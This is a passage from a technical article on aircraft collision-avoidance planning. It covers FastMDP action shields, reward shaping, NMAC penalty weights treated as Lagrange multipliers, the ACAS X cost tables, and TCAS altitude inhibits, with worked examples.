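In crowded airspace, every action may be unsafe because the intruders' reachable sets may cover everywhere the aircraft can get to in the next few seconds. The simulated aircraft cannot fly slower than 25 m/s, and its turn radius at a 20° bank is about 175 m at that speed and almost 1.4 km at 70 m/s. Planning further ahead gives earlier warning but also enlarges the sets, which makes it more likely that no safe action exists.

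The second part of the theorem, that the aircraft always makes progress, depends on the destination's attraction. At 10 km from the destination, this attraction adds less than 0.01 points to the score, so even a small intruder penalty outweighs it, and steady traffic could keep turning the aircraft away.

A sound proof would have to start from a state in which the aircraft can still escape, and show that it can always move to another such state. *Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) uses the established term "viability kernel" for the set of all states from which some way of flying avoids failure forever. Outside this set, the aircraft will eventually fail however it is flown, even if nothing has gone wrong yet.

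With several aircraft, the boundary of this set is hard to work out. *Resolving Conflicting Constraints in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Layered Safety* (Choi, Aloor and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulation of three air taxis in a state from which any two, on their own, could have stayed apart. All three tried to avoid each other but still broke the safety distance, because a turn that resolved one conflict made another worse. Control engineers call such a state a leaky corner. Choi and colleagues proved that an aircraft has a way out if no more than one other aircraft is within a certain range, but even then the others' manoeuvres may conflict with each other. In Taye and colleagues' scenario, up to 32 aircraft fly through the same area.

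### The shield and its deadlock

An action shield removes the actions it classifies as unsafe, and the policy then chooses among the rest. Taye and colleagues' shield removes any action that leads to a state with a negative value.

This test uses the same score as the planner, so the destination affects what counts as safe. With the destination 10 km away, the shield blocks positions within about 360 m of an intruder's current position, if the reachable set extends that far. With the destination 1 km away, the goal's value is much higher and the blocked distance shrinks to about 63 m, well inside the NMAC distance. The shield is therefore weakest near vertiports, where traffic converges. A shield based directly on distance would not have this fault.

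The altitude term could cause the opposite problem. If the shield uses the full score, every action below the penalty altitude gets the same penalty, 1,000 minus the altitude. The destination is worth at most 200, so below an altitude of 800 every action has a negative value, and the shield blocks them all, even a climb.

When the shield blocks every action, Taye and colleagues call it a deadlock. The planner then switches briefly to emergency commands. Normal commands set flight-path and bank angles of up to about 20°. The emergency commands range from −180° to 180°, and the smallest in magnitude is 18°. Some specify a climb steeper than vertical or a bank that turns the aircraft upside down.

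The researchers accept that these manoeuvres would break passenger comfort limits. More seriously, an air taxi could not fly many of them. The simulation allows them because its simple flight model has no equations for lift or stalling. The modelled turn rate is also proportional to the tangent of the bank angle, so it grows without limit as the bank approaches 90°. Some of the drop from 9.96 to 2.12 NMACs may therefore come from escapes that are possible only in simulation.

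### Why reward shaping made a difference

Reward shaping adds extra rewards to guide an agent's behaviour. Taye and colleagues used a form based on a potential Φ, a number attached to each state:

F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

In an exact MDP, these extra rewards cannot change the best policy. Over a flight, their discounted values are γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀), then γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁), and so on. Each positive term cancels the next negative one, so over a long flight the sum leaves −Φ(s₀), which depends only on the starting state. Every policy's total changes by the same amount, so the policies' ranking stays the same.

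This argument doesn't apply to Taye and colleagues' planner, which scores one position at a time from the nearest peaks and wells. Because it never adds up rewards over a flight, there is no series of terms to cancel, and the effect of shaping depends on where the program applies it.

The simplest option would have no effect even here. The potential is the planner's own value function V, so adding F to each action's score would give (1 + γ)V(s′) − V(s). The term V(s) is the same for every action, and the positive factor 1 + γ doesn't change how the actions rank, so the planner would make the same choices.

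Since the NMACs fell sharply, the program probably applies the shaping earlier, for example by changing the sizes of the peaks and wells. That would change how much progress the planner trades for separation. With a destination 1 km away, doubling an intruder's penalty from 500 to 1,000 would increase the distance at which the penalty cancels out the destination's reward from 63 m to 86 m. If the shaping worked this way, a designer might get the same benefit by retuning the penalty weights. The published listing doesn't include the shaping term, so the cause remains uncertain.

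### Searching for the right penalty

In *Optimized and Trusted Collision Avoidance for Unmanned Aerial Vehicles*, Sunberg, Kochenderfer and Pavone (2016) instead started with the risk they were willing to accept and looked for a penalty weight that would produce it.

Their simulation has one drone flying at 30 m/s and one intruder flying at 60 m/s, both at the same fixed altitude. The drone knows the intruder's position perfectly. The intruder makes random turns and never reacts to the drone. An NMAC is any approach within 500 ft, and it ends the encounter. At each step the reward is:

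R = −1 + 100 × (at the goal) − 100 × (first deviation) − λ × (NMAC)

Each bracket is 1 if the event happens and 0 otherwise. The −1 encourages the drone to arrive quickly. The deviation penalty applies once, the first time the drone leaves its planned path, however far it strays. Sunberg and colleagues chose this because any departure from the plan could disrupt schedules, prevent the drone from completing its mission or require a human to monitor it.

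The weight λ sets the size of the penalty for an NMAC. With λ at 1,000, leaving the path is worthwhile only if it cuts the probability of an NMAC by about 10 percentage points. With λ at 31,600, the largest value in the study, a cut of about 0.3 points is enough. The researchers propose choosing λ by trying a range of values, or by repeatedly halving the interval that contains a suitable one, until the policy meets the required risk ratio.

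### The weight as a Lagrange multiplier

There is a mathematical reason to expect this search to work. The designer wants a constrained MDP, which the blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) describes as an MDP with several reward functions, one to maximise and the others to restrict the choice of policy.

Let J(π) be the expected total of all the terms except the NMAC penalty under policy π, and let P(π) be the probability of an NMAC. The designer wants to maximise J(π) while keeping P(π) at or below a limit ε. The standard method is to combine the two in a Lagrangian:

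L(π, λ) = J(π) − λ(P(π) − ε)

For a fixed λ, the term λε is the same for every policy, so maximising L is the same as maximising J(π) − λP(π). An encounter can include only one NMAC, so this expression equals the total reward in Sunberg and colleagues' formula, and their penalty weight is a Lagrange multiplier.

Now suppose that, for some λ, the policy with the highest total reward is π\*, and that its NMAC probability is exactly ε. Any other policy π that respects the limit satisfies:

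J(π) ≤ J(π\*) − λ(P(π\*) − P(π)) ≤ J(π\*)

The first step holds because π\* has the highest total reward, and the second because P(π) is no larger than ε. So no permitted policy does better than π\*, and using the penalty solves the constrained problem. Raising λ never increases the NMAC probability of the best policy, so repeatedly halving the search interval converges on the right value of λ.

These results assume that the computer finds the best policy for each λ. Sunberg and colleagues' method only approximates that policy, and they call their expectation that a suitable λ exists a heuristic. In Taye and colleagues' planner, the intruder penalty multiplies a function of distance instead of a probability, so no weight corresponds to a stated level of risk.

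The right λ also depends on the encounters used to find it. In one set of 10,000 simulated encounters, 1,009 ended in an NMAC when the drone took no action, so a risk ratio of 5% would limit the probability of an NMAC to about 0.5% per encounter. With a different mix of encounters, the same λ would give a different risk. Since the limit applies to the average, the policy may meet it while leaving one rare type of encounter very dangerous.

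### When no finite weight will do

The search must fail in some cases. The simplest is when no policy can meet the limit, perhaps because some encounters begin too late for any manoeuvre to help. A larger λ then brings the risk closer to its minimum, but that minimum is above the limit.

A suitable weight can also be missing when the limit is attainable. Suppose there are three policies and the limit is 5%:

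| Policy | Reward, J | NMAC probability, P |
|---|---|---|
| Bold | 100 | 10% |
| Moderate | 60 | 5% |
| Cautious | 50 | 0% |

The moderate policy is the best one that meets the limit, but no value of λ selects it. The bold policy has the highest total when λ is below 500, and the cautious policy does when λ is above 500. At exactly 500, the bold and cautious policies tie at 50, while the moderate policy scores 35. A small change in λ across 500 therefore moves the risk from 10% to zero. *Risk-aware Path and Motion Planning for a Tethered Aerial Visual Assistant* (2020) warns that planners that fold risk into the reward can behave this way, switching abruptly between too much caution and too much risk.

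Choosing between the bold and cautious policies by coin toss would meet the 5% limit with an average reward of 75, which is higher than the moderate policy's. Constrained problems often have solutions that choose at random like this, but the penalty alone isn't enough to determine the right mix. Massiani and colleagues give an example where only one penalty balances risk and reward, and at that penalty every policy gets the same score, from one that never fails to one that always fails.

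A limit of zero is different. Massiani and colleagues proved that for a system without randomness, a large enough finite penalty makes the best policy avoid failure whenever that is possible. The result needs bounded rewards, and a maximum time T between the moment when failure becomes unavoidable and the failure itself. In discrete time, any penalty above this threshold is enough:

p\* = [ R(1 − γ^(T+1)) / (1 − γ) + (A − B) / γ − V₀ ] / γ^T

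R is the largest reward per step once failure is unavoidable. A is the largest reward for an action that gives up the chance of escape, and B is the smallest reward for one that keeps it. V₀ is the lowest value of any state in the viability kernel. The formula compares the most the agent could gain before failing with the least it could gain by staying safe, then divides by γ^T because the penalty can be delayed by up to T steps.

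That division can greatly change the threshold. If R and A are 1, B and V₀ are 0, and T is 30 steps, the threshold is about 38 when γ is 0.99 but about 250 when γ is 0.9. A designer who lowers γ without raising the penalty may lose the protection.

The theorem doesn't apply when the intruder moves at random. Suppose a deviation of size d incurs a penalty of d points and leaves an NMAC probability of e^(−d). If the NMAC weight λ is above 1, the best deviation is ln λ, which leaves a probability of 1/λ. Keeping the probability to one in 1,000 then requires a weight of at least 1,000, and no finite weight reduces it to zero. Sunberg and colleagues' problem is closer to this example because they draw the intruder's turns from a normal distribution, which has no upper limit.

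A designer can avoid searching for λ by giving the planner an explicit limit on the probability of failure. *ConstrainedZero* (Moss, Jamgochian and colleagues, 2024) describes a planner that estimates each action's failure probability and chooses the highest-scoring action within the limit. In a problem modelled on ACAS X, with the NMAC penalty removed and the limit set at 1%, the planner had no NMACs in 100 simulated encounters. This is encouraging, but 100 encounters without an NMAC only put the risk below about 3%.

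If no action meets the 1% limit, the planner relaxes it until at least one does. The limit is therefore a target, and a designer still has to test how often the planner misses it. A version that Moss and colleagues trained with a fixed limit did worse, with NMACs in about 3% of encounters.

### A rule that people can check

Sunberg and colleagues were concerned that regulators might not trust an optimised policy, however well it performed in simulation, because its behaviour is complex and hard to predict. They therefore put the optimisation on top of a simple rule, which they call a trusted resolution logic.

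The rule starts with a required separation D and a set of possible headings. For each heading, it calculates how close the two aircraft would come if both flew straight. It discards the headings that would bring them closer than D, then picks the remaining one nearest to the direction of the goal. If none is left, it picks the heading with the largest miss distance. The rule therefore always produces a heading, without a separate set of emergency manoeuvres like those in Taye and colleagues' shield.

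A fixed separation distance D has to be large because the intruder may turn, but a large D causes many unnecessary deviations. Sunberg and colleagues let the optimised policy choose D at each step, from 500 ft to 2,000 ft. The reward therefore determines the required separation, which the rule then enforces as a limit whenever some heading can satisfy it. The researchers argue that if regulators have approved the rule for that whole range of D, they should find the optimised version easier to approve.

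Sunberg and colleagues compared this design with the same rule at a fixed D and with a policy that chose the turn rate directly. They estimated the risk ratio from 10,000 encounters that would all have ended in an NMAC without avoidance, an efficient way to measure a rare event. At a risk ratio of 5%, the fixed rule caused 31% more deviations than the direct policy. Letting D vary cut the excess to 18%, which they call the price of trustworthiness.

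At that ratio, one in 20 of these encounters still ended in an NMAC, so people can trust the drone to follow a rule they understand, but not to avoid every NMAC. The rule limits the predicted miss distance, which is calculated as if the intruder will fly straight, although it turns at random. The test conditions were also favourable, with perfect sensing, a single intruder, no terrain, and the same model of the intruder's turns that the researchers had used to optimise the policy.

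### Strict limits among many aircraft

More recent studies have tested strict limits in heavier traffic. *Time-To-Reach Separation and Safety Filtering for Safe, Fair, and Efficient Multi-Agent Coordination* (Low, Aloor and colleagues, 2026) simulates eight air taxis that must stay at least 500 m apart as they merge into one corridor. A safety filter on each aircraft changes its intended turn and acceleration as little as possible while keeping it safe from its most critical neighbour.

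Sometimes no command can satisfy the limit. The filter then allows a violation of size ξ and adds 10ξ, plus a very small quadratic term, to the quantity it minimises, so the limit becomes a penalty again, with a weight of 10.

Low and colleagues tried three designs in 100 random scenarios. In the first, each aircraft runs its own filter. In the second, aircraft closer to the corridor have priority and the others work around them. Both allow violations only after the strict version has failed. The third is a central filter that controls all the aircraft together and allows violations, at a cost, from the start. The table gives the percentage of scenarios in which every aircraft arrived without a violation:

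| Guidance | No filter | Separate filters | Priority filters | Central filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 19 | 90 | 87 | 72 |
| Arrivals 10 s apart | 43 | 95 | 96 | 93 |

When aircraft took the fastest route, the central filter did clearly worse than the others. Low and colleagues explain that it permits more frequent but milder violations and spreads avoidance across all the aircraft. This is to be expected when a limit is always a penalty, although the designs also differ in other ways. Spacing out the arrivals brought all three filters above 90%, because fewer aircraft competed for the same airspace.

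Choi and colleagues also found that a filter needs to be combined with earlier planning. They trained air-taxi policies to avoid being close to several aircraft at once, and added a filter that handles one pair of aircraft at a time. In simulated merging traffic over the San Francisco Bay Area, aircraft were closer than the required 1,500 ft in 0.021% of the recorded data, compared with 0.055% for a policy trained without safety measures. Where two corridors crossed, the figures were almost equal, at 0.056% and 0.058%.

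A planner can also create a safe action by moving the other aircraft. *Plan-and-Avoid* (Tekaslan, Atkins and Neogi, 2026) studied forced landings, in which an aircraft without engine power has very few choices. Its planner first looks for a landing path that avoids traffic. If conflicts remain, it keeps that path fixed and instructs nearby aircraft to move, after checking that each new manoeuvre doesn't cause another conflict.

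In more than 900 simulated landings among recorded traffic from the Washington, D.C., area, the method found a workable instruction for all 575 conflicts. The slowest response took 5.7 seconds, including a one-second allowance for communication, but 6.5% of the instructions missed the 35-second standard for timely warning. The method also depends on the other aircraft receiving and following its instructions, so it offers no protection against an intruder that does not cooperate.

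## ACAS X: a table that weighs collisions against alerts

ACAS X decides when to warn a pilot by looking up expected penalties in a table calculated before the flight. The penalties cover only near misses and the disturbance that advisories cause, so ACAS X weighs fewer factors than FastMDP. The approach comes from reports that Lincoln Laboratory, a research centre at MIT, wrote for the US aviation authorities in 2010 and 2011. Its engineers wanted to replace the hand-written rules of TCAS.

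### How TCAS chooses an advisory

*Model-Based Optimization of Airborne Collision Avoidance Logic* (Kochenderfer, Chryssanthacopoulos and colleagues, 2010) describes how TCAS triggers an alert. TCAS projects both aircraft forward in straight lines and estimates the time until their closest approach by dividing the distance to the intruder by the closing speed. An intruder 15,000 ft away and closing at 500 ft/s, for example, is 30 seconds away. If the time and the projected vertical separation are both below set thresholds, TCAS issues a resolution advisory, which is an instruction to manoeuvre.

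TCAS chooses a direction by projecting a climb and a descent. Each projection allows five seconds for the pilot to react, then a quarter-g acceleration to 1,500 ft/min. TCAS chooses the direction that doesn't take the ownship through the intruder's altitude, provided it gives enough separation. Otherwise it chooses the direction that gives more separation. It then selects the mildest sufficient instruction in that direction. In an example from Katz and colleagues, the required separation is 400 ft. Levelling off would not achieve it but a descent at 1,500 ft/min would, so TCAS selects that descent rather than one at 2,500 ft/min.

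Katz and colleagues cite estimates that TCAS cuts the risk of a mid-air collision by a factor of about 8 if only one aircraft carries it, and about 62 if both do and their pilots follow its instructions.

The rules are hard to change, however. A straight-line projection ignores the chance that the intruder might level off or climb, so engineers added many special rules for such cases. By 2010, according to Kochenderfer and colleagues, the reasons for some of them had been lost, and an attempt to correct one part of the logic had unexpectedly affected others. Traffic had also become denser, and TCAS was issuing many unnecessary advisories near busy airports.

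For ACAS X, engineers specify how aircraft move and the penalty for each outcome, and a computer works out when to alert. According to slides from the Federal Aviation Administration, engineers can adjust the model of aircraft motion, the penalties built into the table, and the penalties that the system adds during flight.

### The state and the advisories

Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos (2011), in *Robust Airborne Collision Avoidance through Dynamic Programming*, describe an early version of the vertical logic in detail. Its state has five variables:

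| Variable | Range | Number of values |
|---|---|---|
| Intruder's altitude relative to the ownship | −1,000 to 1,000 ft | 21 |
| Ownship's vertical rate | −2,500 to 2,500 ft/min | 21 |
| Intruder's vertical rate | −2,500 to 2,500 ft/min | 21 |
| Time until the aircraft meet horizontally, τ | 0 to 40 s | 41 |
| Current advisory and the pilot's response to it | – | 23 |

Multiplying the numbers in the last column gives about 8.7 million states. One processor core calculated the whole table, which took up 263 MB, in under a minute.

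The first advisory tells the pilot to climb or descend at 1,500 ft/min or more. The system can later strengthen it to 2,500 ft/min, reverse it, weaken it again or end it. This early version leaves out milder instructions such as "do not climb", but Katz and colleagues report that ACAS Xa, the version for airliners, uses the same set of vertical advisories as TCAS.

In the model, the pilot takes five seconds to respond to a first advisory and three seconds to respond to a later one. The last state variable counts down these delays. With the delay and the quarter-g acceleration, a level aircraft that receives its first advisory 20 seconds before the two aircraft meet can move about 335 ft vertically by then, compared with only about 85 ft if the advisory comes 10 seconds before.

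When a pilot isn't following an advisory, the model draws the aircraft's vertical acceleration each second from a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 3 ft/s². The intruder always moves this way and never reacts to the ownship. The optimisation therefore accounts for unlikely manoeuvres that a straight-line projection would miss, and weights each by its probability.

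A fixed delay doesn't capture how much real pilots' response times vary. *Collision Avoidance System Optimization with Probabilistic Pilot Response Models* (Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer, 2011) models the pilot as having a one-in-six chance of responding in each second after a first advisory, and a one-in-four chance after the advisory changes. It tests two assumptions about a pilot who hasn't yet responded to a change, who either stops following any advisory or keeps following the old one.

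This detail changed the advice for cases where both aircraft are level and the pilot is already following a descend advisory. The second model produced a region where the best action was to ask for a faster descent. The first model produced none, because it assumed a three-in-four chance that the pilot would stop descending altogether if asked to descend faster. Withholding the request is optimal under that assumption, but a real pilot seems unlikely to respond that way.

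The actions available to the system matter as much as the model. *Collision Risk and Operational Impact of Speed Change Advisories* (Katz, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2022) tests a system that keeps the usual ACAS X cost structure but can only speed the aircraft up or slow it down. In one set of encounters, its risk ratios were 6 to 69 times those of the versions that use vertical or horizontal maneuvers. In a head-on encounter, slowing down only delays the collision, whatever the penalties are.

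### What each outcome costs

Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos used these costs:

| Event | Cost |
|---|---|
| NMAC | 1 |
| First advisory | 0.01 |
| Strengthening an advisory | 0.009 |
| Reversing an advisory | 0.01 |
| Each second without an advisory | −0.0001 |

The last entry is a small reward that encourages the system to end an advisory once the danger has passed. The Federal Aviation Administration's slides list the same five numbers as rewards, with the signs reversed.

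As in the textbook example, the penalty for an NMAC is 100 times the penalty for an alert, so an advisory scores better than never alerting only if it cuts the NMAC probability by more than one percentage point. The reward for not alerting raises this threshold slightly. An advisory that lasts 30 seconds loses another 0.003 in reward, so it has to cut the probability by more than 1.3 percentage points.

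Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos say they chose the costs somewhat arbitrarily, though they deliberately set the cost of an alert well below that of an NMAC. The 2010 report used an alert cost of 0.1 for its example policies, and some of the 2011 experiments used 0.001. The number of alerts worth accepting to prevent one NMAC therefore ranged from 10 to 1,000 across the group's work. Engineers later tuned the costs in simulation.

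### Three steps backwards by hand

As in the textbook example, the computer works backwards from the meeting, but here it uses costs instead of rewards and doesn't discount them. A small problem that includes the pilot's delay shows how the costs add up over three steps.

Suppose each step lasts 10 seconds. In each step the intruder climbs 150 ft with probability 0.4, descends 150 ft with probability 0.4, or stays level with probability 0.2. The ownship flies level unless the system issues an advisory. The pilot takes one step to react, then climbs or descends 250 ft per step (1,500 ft/min). An advisory adds a penalty of 0.01 and stays in force until the aircraft meet. An NMAC adds a penalty of 1 and occurs if the aircraft are less than 100 ft apart vertically when they meet.

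With 10 seconds left, the pilot has no time to respond. If the intruder is level with the ownship, an NMAC occurs only if the intruder stays level, so the cost is 0.20 without an advisory and 0.21 with one. If the intruder is 150 ft above or below, it has a 0.4 chance of moving into the ownship's path, so the cost is 0.40 without an advisory and 0.41 with one. Issuing no advisory has the lower cost in both cases.

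With 20 seconds left, an advisory moves the ownship 250 ft. When the intruder is level and the system commands a descent, an NMAC occurs only if the intruder descends twice, leaving the aircraft 50 ft apart. The probability of this is 0.4 × 0.4, or 0.16, so the total cost is 0.17. Using the 10-second values already calculated, the cost of issuing no advisory is 0.2 × 0.20 + 0.8 × 0.40, or 0.36.

With 30 seconds left, the calculation uses the better of the two costs at each 20-second state. The full results are:

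| Intruder's position | 10 s: none | 10 s: advisory | 20 s: none | 20 s: advisory | 30 s: none | 30 s: advisory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.17 | 0.042 | 0.074 |
| 150 ft above or below | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.16 | 0.01 | 0.074 | 0.01 |
| 300 ft above or below | 0 | 0.01 | 0.16 | 0.01 | 0.006 | 0.01 |

"None" means no advisory at this step, followed by the best choice at every later step. "Advisory" means the better of a climb and a descent. With 30 seconds left, the best policy alerts only if the intruder is 150 ft above or below. With 20 seconds left, it alerts at all three positions, and with 10 seconds left, it alerts at none.

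### When waiting is better

When the intruder is exactly level at 30 seconds, the system waits, even though this position looks the most dangerous, because an immediate advisory would commit the ownship to a direction before the intruder has moved up or down. If the system commands a descent now, there is a 0.064 probability that the intruder also descends three times in a row, which would bring the aircraft within 50 ft of each other. If the system waits one step, the intruder will probably have moved up or down, and the ownship can then go the other way with no risk of an NMAC. A risk remains only if the intruder stays level, so the total probability of an NMAC is 0.2 × 0.16, or 0.032. Waiting halves the risk but saves no alerts, since an advisory follows in every case.

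In the full table, alerts also come sooner for an intruder somewhat above or below than for one at nearly the same altitude, when both aircraft are flying level and there is plenty of time left. The full system can reverse a bad first advisory, which makes an early guess less dangerous than in the small example. But a reversal adds another 0.01 in penalties and another three seconds of delay, so waiting is still sometimes better.

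When the intruder is 300 ft away, waiting is better for a different reason. If the system never alerted, the probability of an NMAC would be 0.096, nearly ten times the one-point threshold. The best action at 30 seconds is still to wait, because an advisory at 20 seconds would be just as effective and there is a 40% chance that it won't be needed. The one-point rule doesn't account for this because it compares an advisory with never alerting, whereas the table compares it with waiting and then taking the best action.

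### When no advisory can help

Like the textbook policy, the 2011 table issues no first advisory when a collision can no longer be avoided, which is the case with five seconds or less remaining because the pilot can't respond in time. An advisory would add its own penalty without changing the NMAC probability. Reducing that penalty from 0.01 to a millionth would not change the choice, because any positive penalty makes alerting score worse than not alerting.

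This silence occurs because the modeled pilot always needs five seconds to respond. If the pilot might respond sooner, an advisory is worthwhile whenever it cuts the NMAC probability by more than one percentage point. Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos note that allowing for a faster response extends the alerting region closer to the collision. A more realistic pilot model therefore removes much of the silence without changing the costs.

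A similar fault arose because the model ended an encounter as soon as the aircraft were within 500 ft horizontally. Two aircraft on nearly parallel courses can stay that close for many seconds, during which an advisory could still help. The engineers added five more one-second steps at τ = 0, and the system then issued advisories in this situation too.

### Looking up the table in flight

In real encounters the time to the meeting is itself uncertain, because either aircraft may turn. The 2011 design handles this with a second table, based on the horizontal distance, the relative speed and the direction of relative motion. It gives the probability Dₖ that the aircraft will first be within 500 ft horizontally in k seconds. If Jₖ is the first table's cost for a meeting k seconds away, the system averages these costs over the possible times:

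J(s, a) = Σₖ Dₖ(horizontal state) × Jₖ(vertical state, a)

Another term accounts for the chance that the aircraft won't come that close within the table's 39-second horizon. The split works because a climb or descent barely affects horizontal motion. The two tables together take about 500 MB, while a single table covering every combination would need more than a terabyte.

In one simulated encounter, the expected costs were 0.00928 for a descent, 0.00972 for no advisory and 0.0113 for a climb, so the system commanded a descent. The small gap between the first two costs reflects how uncertain the situation was. The intruder then began to descend faster, and the system reversed its advisory to a climb three seconds after issuing the first one. The aircraft passed 595 ft apart vertically.

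The intruder's position is uncertain too. Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos assumed a sensor with typical errors of 50 ft in distance and 10° in bearing. ACAS X represents this uncertainty as a set of possible states with probabilities, looks up the costs for each state, and averages each action's cost across the states, weighted by probability. If a state falls between the table's grid points, the system interpolates the costs. The table stores costs instead of actions partly because there is no sensible average of "climb" and "descend".

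In the small example, suppose 20 seconds remain and there is a 90% chance that the intruder is 450 ft above and a 10% chance that it is 300 ft above. There is no risk at 450 ft, so a system that used only the most likely position would not alert. The average penalty for not alerting is 0.1 × 0.16, or 0.016, while the penalty for a descend advisory is 0.01 at either position. The advisory is therefore better, and it would be better whenever the chance of the intruder being at 300 ft was above about 6%.

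This method, called QMDP, assumes that all uncertainty about the current state will disappear at the next step. Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos expected it to work well because the choice of advisory has little effect on what the sensors can measure. The assumption may still make waiting look slightly better than it is, since the next measurement will also contain errors.

### Adding costs during flight

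An online cost is a number the system adds to an action's table value during flight to account for requirements that the engineers left out of the table. Examples from Katz and colleagues include discouraging descents at low altitude and adapting the advice to the type of aircraft.

An online cost of 0.005 changes the choice only when two actions are nearly equal. In the table, an NMAC has a cost of 1 and the other costs are small, so an online cost of 10 would outweigh any difference between actions. It would rule out an action unless every available action carried a similar cost.

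ACAS X coordinates two equipped aircraft using large online penalties. The aircraft with the lower transponder address chooses first and sends a message such as "do not climb". The other aircraft then adds a large penalty to every action that the message rules out.

In 2011 simulations with realistic sensor errors, two aircraft using the same table without exchanging messages had about 30 NMACs per million encounters. Sensor errors can lead each system to estimate that its own aircraft is higher, so that both command a climb. When one aircraft had to choose an action compatible with the other's, the rate fell to about 7, compared with 14 for TCAS.

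The weakness of an online cost is that the table doesn't anticipate it. Return to the small example with 30 seconds left and the intruder level, and suppose an online cost rules out descents for the rest of the encounter. The table still gives waiting a cost of 0.042 and a climb a cost of 0.074, so the system waits. But the value of waiting depended on being free to go either way at the next step. Without descents, the true cost of waiting is:

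0.4 × 0.16 + 0.2 × 0.17 + 0.4 × 0.01 = 0.102

The three terms cover the intruder climbing, staying level and descending. An immediate climb would now be the better choice, and the system would have made it if the engineers had included the restriction when they calculated the table. The example exaggerates the effect because its advisories can't be reversed, but the problem arises whenever an online cost removes an option that the table's values assume will be available.

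### Several intruders

A table for two intruders would need at least two more variables, the second intruder's altitude and vertical rate. With 21 values each, they would make the table 441 times as large. ACAS X instead looks up each intruder separately and combines the results.

Following only the advice for the closest intruder can be dangerous. If the ownship is between two intruders and slightly closer to the upper one, it would descend towards the lower one. TCAS starts with a separate advisory for each intruder. If the advisories agree on a direction, it issues the strongest, and if they conflict, it applies further rules. ACAS X has more information because it has a cost for every action against every intruder.

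ACAS X chooses the action whose worst cost over all the intruders is lowest. In an encounter from the 2011 report, the first intruder was a threat and the second was flying away:

| Action | First intruder | Second intruder | Worst cost | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Descend | 0.00595 | 0.00100 | 0.00595 | 0.00695 |
| Climb | 0.00741 | 0.00100 | 0.00741 | 0.00841 |
| No advisory | 0.00601 | 0 | 0.00601 | 0.00601 |

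The worst-cost rule selects a descent. Adding the costs would result in no advisory, even though the second intruder is harmless, because the sum counts the alert cost of 0.001 once for each intruder. Summing therefore tends to delay alerts as traffic becomes denser.

In 500,000 simulated encounters with two intruders and realistic sensor errors, the worst-cost rule had 1.42 NMACs per thousand encounters, the sum had 1.68 and TCAS had 2.96. These figures come from a version without the small reward for silence. The worst-cost rule also alerted in 73% of encounters, compared with 65% for the sum, so some of its advantage may come from alerting more, and a lower alert cost might have narrowed the gap.

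Taking the worst cost also has a flaw, similar to the masking in FastMDP. Suppose one action has a 10% risk of collision with each of two intruders, while another has an 11% risk with one and none with the other. The rule picks the first action, although its total risk is about 19% if the two risks are independent. Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos describe a mixed rule that would avoid this by adding the collision costs but counting only the largest alert cost. They plotted its policy but reported no simulation results for it.

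Neither rule solves the joint problem of avoiding several intruders at once. Each table value assumes that, after the next step, the ownship will be free to take the best actions against that one intruder. If the best escape from one is a climb and from the other a descent, the ownship can't do both, so the values for both intruders are too optimistic. The worst-cost rule can also lead the system to select no manoeuvre. In an example from Katz and colleagues, this happens when intruders are at equal distances on the left and right, where either turn could be equally bad.

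### No destination and no terrain

The ACAS X objective gives no reward for reaching a destination. Kochenderfer and colleagues also left out a penalty for departing from the flight plan, partly because TCAS receives no flight-plan information and partly because reducing unnecessary alerts already reduces deviations. The pilot decides how to return to the route once the advisory ends.

This avoids a problem in the FastMDP planners, where the reward for reaching a nearby destination can outweigh the penalty for approaching an intruder. ACAS X weighs near misses only against alerts and changes of advisory. The simplest version of the objective is the probability of an NMAC plus a weight times the probability of an alert. If the model is correct, the best policy for any weight has the lowest alert rate possible at its level of NMAC risk.

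Because the destination is left out, the same table also works for any route. Its state describes only the current advisory and the two aircraft relative to each other, so the alert penalty has to account for everything else a manoeuvre might disrupt. The penalty for a first descend advisory is 0.01 whether the air below is empty or full of other traffic that the system hasn't detected.

An alert carries a penalty of 0.01 whether the ground is 30,000 ft below or 500 ft below. Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos suggest adding height above the ground to the state, with a large penalty for descend advisories at low altitude. Twenty height bands would increase the table to about 175 million states and more than 5 GB. Even then, the state would describe only the ground directly beneath the aircraft, not a hill ahead. ACAS X keeps the smaller table, so online costs and other safeguards have to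 prevent it from commanding a descent into the ground.

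## Keeping the ground out of the sum: altitude limits, the 2025 Washington collision and fighter aircraft

Airliners use separate systems to avoid the ground and other traffic. TCAS handles traffic, as its successor ACAS X will, while a ground-proximity warning system monitors the aircraft's height and flight path. Neither system adds the two dangers together, but two fixed rules connect them. The traffic system stops issuing resolution advisories close to the ground, and pilots who receive both kinds of warning respond to the ground warning first. On 29 January 2025, an airliner and an Army helicopter collided over Washington, too low for TCAS to issue resolution advisories.

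### The heights at which advisories stop

TCAS gets its height above the ground from a radio altimeter, which times a radio signal to the surface and back. As the aircraft descends, TCAS withdraws its advisories in stages, each at a set height. SKYbrary's *TCAS II RA at Very Low Altitude* reproduces a list of these heights from EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, gives a similar list in its final report on the Washington collision and adds the height at which spoken traffic alerts stop.

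| Height above ground | What TCAS withholds below it |
|---|---|
| 1,550 ft | Advisories to descend faster |
| 1,100 ft | All advisories to descend |
| 1,000 ft | All resolution advisories |
| 500 ft | Spoken traffic alerts |

Each height has a margin of ±100 ft. For example, a descending aircraft stops receiving all resolution advisories at 900 ft, and a climbing one starts receiving them again at 1,100 ft. The NTSB gives 1,450 ft for the first row, which is the bottom of EUROCONTROL's margin. ACAS Xa uses the same heights as TCAS.

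These inhibits are limits rather than penalties. In FastMDP, the penalty for a close enough intruder can outweigh the penalty for flying below the hard deck, but TCAS issues no advisory below 900 ft on an approach, however likely a collision is.

The inhibits rely on the radio altimeter. EUROCONTROL published its list of inhibits as a reminder after TCAS issued an advisory at about 100 ft, apparently because of faulty altimeter data. The altimeter measures only the height directly below the aircraft, so the ground-proximity system has to handle hills ahead.

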